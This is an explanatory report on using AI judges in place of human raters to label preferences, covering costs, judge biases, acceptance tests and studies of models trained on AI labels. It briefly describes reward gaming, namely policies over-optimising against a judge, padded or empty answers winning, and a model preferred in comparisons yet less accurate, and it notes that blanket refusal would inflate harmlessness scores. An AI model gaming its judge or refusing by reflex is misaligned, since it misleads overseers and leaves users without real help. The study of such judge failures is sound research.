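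A judge can score answers directly, one at a time. Each answer then takes a single call, because there is no pair whose order needs swapping. The table keeps the 830-token prompt and assumes 2,500 simultaneous calls, each taking five seconds for a short verdict or 30 seconds for one with reasoning.

| Who scores the 8,192,000 answers | Cost | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters at $1 per score | $8.2 million | 10 weeks |
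| Judge at $0.10 / $0.50, 61 tokens out | $930 | about 5 hours |
| Judge at $2 / $10, 61 tokens out | $18,600 | about 5 hours |
| Judge at $2 / $10, 1,000 tokens out | $95,500 | about 30 hours |

The bulk discount doesn't help here, because if each of the 1,000 steps waited a day for its scores, the run would take almost three years.

OpenAI has sold a version of AI feedback in which customers train one of its models using another model's grades of its answers. It charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini, a small reasoning model, plus the normal rate for the grader's tokens. OpenAI has closed the service to new customers and is winding it down.

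### Stale reward models

A reward model avoids nearly all of these calls, because the judge labels only the 100,000 pairs used to train the reward model. The reward model runs on the developer's own computers and is often much smaller than the judge, so each score costs very little.

The weakness is that the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model learned from, which makes the scores less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. In their summarisation experiment, the average summary grew from 132 characters before reinforcement learning to 164 afterwards, and other such changes are harder to measure than length.

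AI labels make it affordable to refit the reward model periodically on new answers. Ten refits with 20,000 Reddit-sized pairs each would cost about $900 in total for AI labels, compared with $200,000 for human labels at $1 each. Each batch of human labels could also take weeks to arrive. Lee and colleagues still describe repeated refitting as time-consuming, because the developer has to train the reward model every time.

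They propose dropping the reward model and using the judge's scores as the reward, a method they call direct-RLAIF. The judge reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers don't simply take the number it prefers. They read off the probability P(i) that it gives to each possible score i, and compute the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is their weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescale it to between −1 and 1. A reward model is fitted to a sample of early answers, so it becomes less accurate as the answers change during training. The judge avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to such a sample.

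In 60% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, people preferred the policy trained directly on the judge's scores to the one trained through a reward model. The figure falls to 56% after correcting for summary length. Both policies had the same judge, the small model PaLM 2 XS. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement, which their experiment can't separate: the scores stayed up to date, and the policy received them directly rather than through a reward model that copies them imperfectly.

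The researchers chose PaLM 2 XS for direct scoring to save computing power, although a larger version of PaLM 2 agreed with people more often. In the example run, direct scoring takes 8.2 million calls instead of 200,000 and costs $18,600 with the $2 model. For half that amount, the $8 model could label 100,000 pairs, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each call. So a developer with a fixed budget can use a weaker model to score every answer directly, or a stronger one to label pairs for training a reward model, which becomes outdated as the policy changes.

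Direct scoring also leaves over-optimisation in place, since the policy now gets 8.2 million chances to find out what the judge overrates.

### Costs outside the token bill

Someone has to write and test the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts for the summarisation judge alone, on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs that people had already labelled. At current prices, running eleven short prompts over 3,500 pairs costs about $175, while human labels for those pairs would cost $3,500 at $1 each. The researchers could use labels that OpenAI had collected for an earlier project, but a company with a new product or a new set of principles has to buy its own.

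People also have to inspect the finished labels. Li and colleagues had human evaluators check 500 pairs from each main category of prompt. At their price of ¥6.3 per pair, checking just two categories would cost ¥6,300, more than the roughly ¥5,900 cost of the basic AI labels for all 18,500 prompts. Their more careful procedure also needed a correct answer to each mathematics and multiple-choice question for the judge to compare with the model's answer. Public datasets often include these answers, but people have to write them for private data.

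Testing the trained model also costs money. Lee and colleagues showed people about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each set, which comes to 6,000 tasks, or $6,000 at $1 per task. For comparison, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summary dataset with GPT-4 would have cost about $5,300 at 2023 prices. RLHF needs this test too, so it isn't an extra cost of AI feedback, but cheaper labels reduce only part of the total bill.

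The largest risk is a failed training run. When Li and colleagues trained a model on their basic AI labels, people's satisfaction with its answers fell by 4.58%. Redesigning the labelling added only ¥0.03 per prompt, but they had to train the model again. Developers rarely publish the cost of such failures, but Zhu and Kang put the cost of computing power for MiniMax-M1 at about $500,000. Replacing 100,000 human labels at $1 each saves a little under $100,000. If bad AI labels made a run that size 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the expected loss of about $100,000 would cancel the saving.

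### Limits on using another company's model

A company that pays to use another company's model as a judge must accept the provider's terms of service. The large American providers have generally forbidden customers to use their models' outputs, which include labels, to develop competing models. How far this restriction reaches depends on the contract, but a company that trains a model to sort its own customer emails is in a much safer position than one building a rival chatbot. Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

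Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, broke the company's terms by conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported the total, but Anthropic accuses only DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model, by having it grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic attributes a little over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total, and says some of those were for other purposes, such as getting Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

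Even if all 150,000 had been grades, they would have covered only 18 of the 1,000 steps in the example run, far too few to score a large run directly. They would have been enough to label 75,000 pairs in both orders and fit a reward model to the labels, though Anthropic doesn't say what DeepSeek did with the grades.

Anthropic made the attribution itself. It cites matching IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and claims to have traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, but the post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also has a stake because it competes with DeepSeek and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which it defends in the same post. It accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models.

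Anthropic's post lists the signs it looks for, including a huge volume of requests in a narrow area and highly repetitive prompts. An honest customer's ordinary labelling job, which sends the same instructions 200,000 times, fits that description well. A developer would be wise to get written permission first, since the provider could close the account halfway through a run and cut off access to the judge.

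The alternatives are to download an open-weight model, whose licence may have its own conditions, or to use a model the company has trained itself. For a leading AI developer, using its own model avoids the legal problem and is probably the cheapest option. It also leads to the self-reinforcing loop, in which each model is rated by related models.

### The break-even volume

For a small project, the fixed costs can outweigh the saving on each label. Let F be the extra fixed cost of setting up the judge, h the price of a human label and a the price of an AI label. If people check a share c of the AI labels, at a cost of k per check, the judge becomes the cheaper option once the number of labels exceeds

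F / (h − a − c × k)

Suppose an engineer spends $15,000 worth of time on the judge and tries 20 versions of the instructions on 2,000 test pairs. The trials cost $182. The test pairs need good human labels, an average of 2.27 labels per pair when a third rater settles disagreements. People later check 2% of the AI labels in the same way. The second row of the table adds $25,000 to F for a five-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing a $500,000 training run. The engineer's time, the 2% check rate and the rise in risk are guesses.

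| | Human label at $1 | Human label at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and testing only | 20,800 labels | 6,300 labels |
| With the added risk of a failed run | 47,100 labels | 9,000 labels |

Switching from human raters to AI feedback saves money in every cell of the table at the scale of *Constitutional AI*, for which Anthropic's AI judge labeled 182,831 comparisons. A team that wants only 5,000 labels would probably do better to hire people, even at $10 per label.

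At $1 per human label, the 2% check adds 4.5 cents to each AI label, ten times the cost of the judge. Lower token prices therefore save little on short tasks. On long tasks, there may be no break-even point. A person could compare the two web pages for $1.13, while the most expensive judge cost $0.96. If people also check a tenth of that judge's verdicts, at 2.27 human labels per check, each AI label costs $1.22, more than the human comparison, and the developer loses money at any volume.

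The formula treats a human label and an AI label as equally useful. If a developer needed ten AI labels to learn as much as from one human label, the Reddit judgement would cost 4.5 cents instead of 0.45, and switching to AI labels would still save money at high volume. Extra labels can offset random error but not the judge's bias.

Using the same judge for several projects spreads F over more labels. But a developer who replaces the judge with each new model has to test each new judge, and needs new human labels whenever the new policy's answers no longer resemble the old test pairs.

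## How to produce AI labels and check them against people

A cheap AI label is worth using only if the judge usually picks the answer that people would have picked. A developer can test this before training by running the judge on pairs of answers that people have also compared. Before that test, the developer has to choose the judge and write its instructions.

### Choosing the judge

Within one family of models, larger judges agree with people more often. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on pairs of Reddit summaries. The largest picked the same summary as the human rater 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. Random guessing would give 50%. The smallest judge was the same size as the policy, so a developer who uses the policy to label its own answers should expect more errors than a larger judge would make.

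A judge from another developer may avoid self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, beyond their merit. This matters most when different models wrote the two answers. Li and colleagues, for example, had a ChatGPT model judge sets of answers that included some by ChatGPT. If the same policy writes both answers, the judge can't favour one because of its author, but it may still favour whichever sounds more like its own writing.

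### Writing the instructions

A constitution saves work when one standard, such as avoiding harm, applies to many kinds of prompt. A rubric can be more specific, for example by requiring the right dose in an answer about a drug, but somebody has to write one for each task.

Longer prompts don't reliably improve agreement with human raters. When Lee and colleagues replaced a short request for the better answer with detailed guidance like that given to human raters, agreement rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt cut agreement to 69.8%. On harmlessness, adding two examples to the short prompt raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

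In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising American doctors and rank all eight answers. Removing the judges' rubric left 91.5% of the pairwise results unchanged. That rubric listed general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which a capable judge probably considers anyway, so the result may not apply to rubrics that name specific facts.

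The instructions also have to ask for either a comparison of answers or a score for each one. A comparison produces the label that a reward model or DPO needs. Single scores take fewer calls and suit direct scoring during training, but judges use the scale differently. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Scores have order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the criteria, or of the possible scores, can shift the result. Averaging over several orders reduces the problem but adds back calls that single scores were meant to save.

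In tests by Lee and colleagues, asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict raised agreement with human raters by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points with the short prompt, and by at most 0.6 with the detailed one. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement. These tests used 2023 models, and a current judge may gain more from reasoning, so it is worth trying a few hundred pairs with and without it. If the judge reasons first, its probabilities may need a cap, as in Anthropic's original experiments.

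### One label from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants an AI judge to compare a warm answer and a blunt one to a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. The prompt contains the instructions, the user's message and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with "Preferred response=". The developer records the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, then repeats the call with the answers swapped.

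| Call | Shown first | Shown second | P("1") | P("2") | Share for the warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warm | Blunt | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 |
| 2 | Blunt | Warm | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40 |

The two probabilities add up to 0.90 because the judge gives some probability to other tokens, so the developer divides by their sum. The judge preferred the first answer both times, which means that its two verdicts contradict each other. But it was surer when the warm answer came first, and the average keeps that information:

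(0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60

The soft label is 0.60 for the warm answer and 0.40 for the blunt one. It trains the reward model towards a score gap of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. If the developer had made only one call and recorded only the winner, the label would have been 1 for whichever answer came first and 0 for the other.

An average of 0.60 can also come from 0.99 in one order and 0.21 in the other, which would suggest that the judge chooses mostly by position, so both numbers are worth storing. If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the developer can ask for a written score for each answer in both orders and average the scores, as Li and colleagues did.

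### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which the judge's label matches the human label. To calculate it, the developer turns each soft label into a plain choice, so that anything above 0.50 for answer A counts as A, and divides the number of matches by the number of pairs. This invented sample has eight pairs:

| Pair | Prompt | AI label for A | Judge's pick | Human pick | Match |
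|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice | 0.60 | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | Advice | 0.91 | A | A | Yes |
| 3 | Advice | 0.22 | B | B | Yes |
| 4 | Advice | 0.45 | B | B | Yes |
| 5 | Advice | 0.70 | A | B | No |
| 6 | Advice | 0.35 | B | B | Yes |
| 7 | Maths | 0.88 | A | B | No |
| 8 | Maths | 0.65 | A | A | Yes |

The labels match on six of the eight pairs, so the agreement rate is 75%. It is 83% on advice and 50% on maths. Eight pairs are far too few to rely on. A measured rate of 78% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points with 100 pairs and about ±3.6 with 500.

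The human labels contain errors too. Take the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's raters, who picked the better answer with probability p = 0.84. If the judge picks it with probability q, and its errors are independent of the rater's, then

agreement = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

A perfect judge would match a single rater only 84% of the time, and a judge with 78% agreement would be right on about 91% of pairs. The 91% estimate assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the raters', which is doubtful. If both overrate long answers, they will make some of the same mistakes, and the formula will overstate the judge's accuracy.

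Lee and colleagues compare their judge's 78% agreement with human raters to the 73–77% agreement among people on the same summary dataset. The comparison favors the judge because they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident.

On harder material, people may agree much less. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had language researchers label 400 pairs as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. The two researchers whose labels passed quality checks agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.48. A developer whose raters agree this little should probably rewrite the raters' instructions before concluding that the AI judge is at fault.

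### Averages that hide a failing task

Li and colleagues' human checks of their GPT-3.5 labels show how much accuracy can vary by task. The multi-stage labels in the table come from their more careful procedure.

| Category | Basic AI labels correct | Multi-stage labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Maths | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
| Other (reasoning, reading, summaries) | 56.60% | 56.60% |
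| All | 58.60% | 68.35% |

The judge did well on open questions but no better than chance on multiple choice. An overall rate can hide this kind of failure if the weak category is small. With 90% open questions and 10% maths, the basic labels would be right 75.8% of the time, and you couldn't tell from that figure alone that the maths labels were close to worthless.

Li and colleagues explain that the judge couldn't solve all the problems itself and tended to reward detail and attractive style over correctness. In their method, the judge first extracts the final result from each answer and checks it against a reference. A correct answer then ranks above a wrong one. If both are correct, the judge compares their reasoning. If both are wrong, the pair counts as a tie and isn't used to train the reward model.

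The rise from 55.55% to 80% on maths is large, but part of it may come from how the researchers counted. They left ties out of the accuracy figures, and the new method turns every pair of wrong answers into a tie, so the two columns don't cover quite the same pairs. The method did not improve accuracy in the "other" category, where more than 40% of labels stayed wrong.

### Position

A high agreement rate on every task still doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide the quirks of individual judges. For example, a judge that errs mainly when the shorter answer is better teaches the policy to pad its answers.

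Position bias is the easiest of these errors to measure. The developer swaps the answers and counts how often the winner changes. The largest PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that guessed at random would change its verdict half the time, so a rate well above 50% means the judge is choosing by position.

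The direction of position bias is hard to predict. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and leaned much less towards the second summary. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, but in a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore has to measure position bias with its own prompt and kind of answer.

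Averaging both orders removes most of the bias from the final label, but it can't recover distinctions missing from the judge's labels. In tests by Awuni and colleagues, four families of older open-weight models changed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which also discarded any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Frequent reversals are a good reason to try a stronger judge.

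### Length and empty phrases

In the medical rankings, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher out of eight, after Ansari and colleagues accounted for which model wrote it. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, since they can cover more of what a doctor needs. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers still got undeserved high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

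*On the Role of Citations* found no length bias in one of its four judges, a model called Skywork. Human raters can also be swayed by length, so a judge can have a high agreement rate with them and still have a length bias.

A direct test is to take two answers that people have already compared and lengthen the one they rejected without adding information, for example by restating the question or adding a paragraph of general encouragement. A sound judge should still reject it. The developer can also enter a reply that would fit almost any prompt, such as a promise to consider the problem carefully from every angle, and count how often the judge prefers it to a short, correct answer. Both tests are cheap because they need no new human labels.

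### Self-preference

On average, the judges in the medical experiment ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answers. All eight favored their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The judges ranked the answers without seeing who wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the effect shrank by 0.09 positions. They haven't finished the review by physicians, so nobody yet knows how far each judge's ranking of its own answers differs from a doctor's.

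How often a judge picks its own work is a poor measure of self-preference, because its work may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the whole panel also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, and Opus placed itself only 0.97 positions higher than the panel did. Awuni and colleagues found the same problem when measuring how much judges favour other models from their own family. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, both families had a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

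*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for ten recent models. Each model selected 20 story elements from a list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections without knowing who had made them. The models' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers accounted for selection quality and each judge's harshness, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied. But telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the claim was true.

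These findings are compatible if self-preference comes mostly from wording, since the medical answers contained prose by the models and the story selections did not. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges could predict the text of their own family much better, and that accounting for this cut the measured family effect by 61%. Preference labels almost always concern prose, so the medical experiment is the better guide. The story experiment is still a good reason to remove authors' names from the prompt.

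The basic test for self-preference is to have several judge models from different developers rate the same answers and check whether any of them favours its own. On hard questions, a judge may vote for a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, regardless of which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by a similar model, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

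### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of two small base models, each copy on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Those three models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other.

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 38% of the time when Gemini is. Each student's win rate averages 50% across the two judges and is 12 points higher than that when its own teacher judges, so the leakage score is 12/50, or 24%. The actual scores for this pair of teachers were 23.6% with Mistral 7B students and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B students. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero, so a shared history doesn't always produce the bias. Leakage grew with the share of the training data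 that came from the teacher.

These are 2024 models, and newer pairs could behave differently. The test is still useful for choosing between a new policy and an old one. In the self-reinforcing loop, every new policy has learned from the judge. If the judge's labels or answers trained only the new policy, an outside judge or human raters should compare the two. Leakage is harder to spot than ordinary self-preference because the models' names may not reveal the connection, and most developers don't publish their training data.

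### Earlier scores

A judge's verdict can shift towards an earlier one in its prompt, an error known as anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the answer as a revision and included a low earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

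They also tested GPT-4.1 on marketing messages that people had classified. When the prompt presented a wrong label as an earlier result, the model switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages (about 10%) it had classified correctly on its own. Asking the model to reason first didn't solve the problem. A warning to ignore the earlier result kept accuracy steady on the messages but failed in a scoring test.

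The simplest protection against anchoring is to leave earlier scores out. A second judge checking the first one's labels should see the prompt and the answers but not the labels. Human checkers shouldn't see the labels either, since psychologists first described anchoring in people. If a product has to include earlier scores, the developer can insert random ones and measure how much the verdicts change.

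### An acceptance test

Before training on the labels, the developer needs to compare them with human judgements on pairs that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. If it tries 20 prompts on the same 500 pairs, the highest score will be partly due to luck, and the developer needs new pairs to measure how much.

Suppose the product handles advice, open questions, maths and harmful requests. The developer draws 400 pairs of each type from the current policy's answers. Two raters judge each pair, a third judges it if they disagree, and another rater judges every pair separately. That averages 3.27 labels per pair, or about $5,200 for all 1,600 pairs at $1 per label.

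The extra rater's agreement with the majority is a realistic target for the AI judge. If raters are right 84% of the time, the extra rater will match the majority on about 79% of pairs. The developer could accept a judge that comes within five percentage points of that, so at least 74% in this example. The target should be calculated separately for each type of prompt. The five-point allowance is a matter of judgement, and a medical product should allow less. With 400 pairs the margin of error is about four points, so a judge that scores close to the minimum should be tested on a larger sample.

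The tests for position, length, empty phrases, self-preference and anchoring follow, on the same pairs. The results lead to different decisions:

| Result for a type of prompt | Decision |
|---|---|
| Agreement reaches the target and the bias tests find little | Use AI labels, and have people check a small share |
| Agreement is too low, but answers have a correct result | Add reference answers or a program that checks them, then test again |
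| Agreement is too low and no reference exists | Try a stronger judge; if that fails, keep human raters |
| Agreement is good, but many verdicts change with the order | Keep the averaged soft labels, and try a stronger judge |
| Padded or empty answers beat good ones | Don't train on the labels; change the instructions or the judge |
| The judge favours its own answers or its students' | Use a judge from another family wherever the pairs mix authors |
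| The human raters barely agree with one another | Clarify what they should prefer before testing any judge |

A judge can pass on advice and fail on maths, in which case the developer can switch to AI labels for advice alone.

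## Whether models trained on AI labels turn out as good

A judge can pass the acceptance test and still train a poor model, because the test checks the judge's labels rather than the model's answers, which are all that users see. The fairest comparison is to train one copy of a model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then ask people which copy answers better. Lee and colleagues did this for summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation.

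### The direct comparison

Every policy in the trial started from the small model PaLM 2 XS. The researchers reused existing human comparisons, namely OpenAI's summary dataset and over 40,000 pairs for each type of conversation. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest size, then used each reward model to train a separate policy.

For summaries and helpful conversation, evaluators ranked the answers of the starting model and both trained policies, with no ties allowed.

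| How often people preferred the first to the second | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful conversation | Helpful, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The "equal length" columns estimate how often a policy would win if its answers were the same length as its rival's. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and length accounts for more than half of their apparent advantage. The correction affects both kinds of label about equally, so it doesn't change the comparison between them.

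For harmless conversation, evaluators marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful. They found 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels. Only on this task did the two kinds of label give significantly different results. But a model that refused every awkward question would score 100%, so the score can't show whether the safer model was also more useful.

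On the other two tasks, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, but this does not show that they were equally good. The study used about 2,000 sets of answers in total. If 500 went into one comparison, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, enough to hide a small advantage for human labels.

The researchers also read some of the summaries themselves. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. In a blind ranking of 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

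### Reward models that predict people less well

The reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting human choices. On summary pairs kept out of training, it picked the summary people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. On helpful conversation, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. The policies trained with AI feedback and with human feedback still performed about equally well.

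A second experiment gives another reason not to rely on reward-model accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels from a short prompt, which matched people on 76.1% of pairs, with labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning, which matched on 78.0%. The reward model trained on the short-prompt labels predicted human choices better, at 77.9% against 74.2%. But people preferred the policy trained on the detailed-prompt labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. A developer who chose between the prompts by reward-model accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The labels' agreement with people did predict the better policy, though with only two policies that could be chance.

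### Smaller judges and mixed labels

In the main comparison, the judge was much larger than the policy. When Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS as the judge for summaries, people still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. The difference was not significant, and both figures were 59% after the length correction. This is surprising, since the small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Its errors may have partly averaged out in the reward model.

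The researchers also tried direct scoring on helpful conversation, using the same model as the judge and the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time, so a model's judgements can improve its own answers at least once.

Training on both human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone. The policy trained on both beat the starting model on 71% of summaries, compared with 74% for the policy trained only on human labels. Neither this difference nor the result of comparing the two policies directly was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that other mixtures might work, such as training on AI labels first and refining the result with human ones, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

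The trial was narrow. It used PaLM 2, a model from 2023, and the tasks were summaries of about 160 characters and single turns of conversation, not code, long documents or agentic tasks. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the length correction. An AI judge also helped choose which saved version of each policy went to the evaluators, so AI feedback influenced even the policy trained on human labels.

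### Anthropic's earlier result

In *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers found assistants trained on AI harmlessness labels more harmless than their RLHF counterparts at a given level of helpfulness. When the AI judge wrote out its reasoning, the resulting assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

However, the two kinds of assistant differed in more than their labels, since only the constitutional one was first trained on its own rewritten answers. Anthropic also told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which put assistants trained on the older labels at a disadvantage because those labels had rewarded evasion. Lee and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't directly compare human with AI feedback. The experiment also can't show that AI labels teach helpfulness, since all its helpfulness labels came from people.

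### Answers that people prefer but find less satisfactory

For helpfulness, the most worrying result comes from Li and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 judge was close to guessing on maths and multiple-choice questions. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and an outside team of about 20 people evaluated it on 240 Chinese prompts. The evaluators, who didn't know which model had written each answer, chose which of two answers they preferred and judged whether each was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and effective in doing what the prompt asked.

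| Model | Satisfactory answers, of 240 | Preference win ratio against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 151 (62.9%) | 50% |
| Basic AI labels, early in training | 150 (62.5%) | 51.5% |
| Basic AI labels, middle | 140 (58.3%) | 58.1% |
| Basic AI labels, late | 131 (54.6%) | 54.4% |
| Multi-stage AI labels, middle | 156 (65.0%) | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the model's answers more often but found fewer of them satisfactory. Li and colleagues explain that the model won comparisons mainly by improving the style of answers that were already good enough. One prompt asked for the total price of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip. Both models gave the correct $28.75, but the trained model also showed how it calculated the tip, and won. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the trained model added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately,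 and the evaluators marked the answer unsatisfactory.

The loss of 11 satisfactory answers could be due to chance, but other results also suggest a real decline. Satisfaction kept falling as training continued. After 360 training steps with the basic labels, the average score on four automatic tests of knowledge, maths and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4, while it stayed at 47.3 with the multi-stage labels. The maths score rose somewhat with the basic labels, even though the judge had labelled maths poorly.

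The model trained with the multi-stage method gave five more satisfactory answers than the starting model, a difference too small to mean much. Its lead of 16 answers over the model trained on the basic labels is more convincing, but even with better labels, the model's test scores fell when training went on too long. The researchers think replacing every judge with GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, would only partly solve the problem.

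Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on human labels. Human raters also tend to like detailed answers, so human labels might have caused some of the same damage. Still, a developer who measures only preferences could mistake a less accurate model for an improved one. The developer would detect the problem by separately asking evaluators whether each answer is correct and does what the user asked.

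### Copying a strong model's answers

A developer could also have a strong model write answers, rather than rate them, and train the policy to imitate those answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue that this simpler method explains much of the apparent success of AI feedback in open-source models.

Developers of those models often fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage could improve a model simply because GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5. To test this, the researchers took a fixed set of prompts and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They fine-tuned one version of each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest. They trained another version only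 by fine-tuning it on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

AI feedback raised most models' win rates by more than ten percentage points over training them to imitate GPT-3.5. But training them to imitate GPT-4 worked as well as AI feedback or better for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the example answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

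They illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile in quality, and the student's around the 40th. A judge that only compares the student's answers can push it towards the best of them, but if the student almost never writes an answer at the 80th percentile, the judge has almost none that good to reward. Imitating the teacher's answers moves the student straight to the teacher's level. AI feedback works better once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher.

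The choice of base model mattered more than whose answers the judge compared. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. A developer whose model barely improves with AI feedback may therefore need a better base model rather than better labels.

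The study's weak point is that no people evaluated the models. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions, but it had also supplied either the answers or the preference labels used to train them. GPT-4 may prefer a model that has copied its prose to one that has only learned from its labels, so preference leakage could have exaggerated the benefit of imitation. However, the researchers expected the set-up to favour AI feedback, because GPT-4 produced both the training labels and the final verdicts using the same instructions.

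Sharma and colleagues don't claim that AI feedback is useless, and they warn against applying their result to human labels. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but comparing can take a language model more compute than writing because it has to read both answers.

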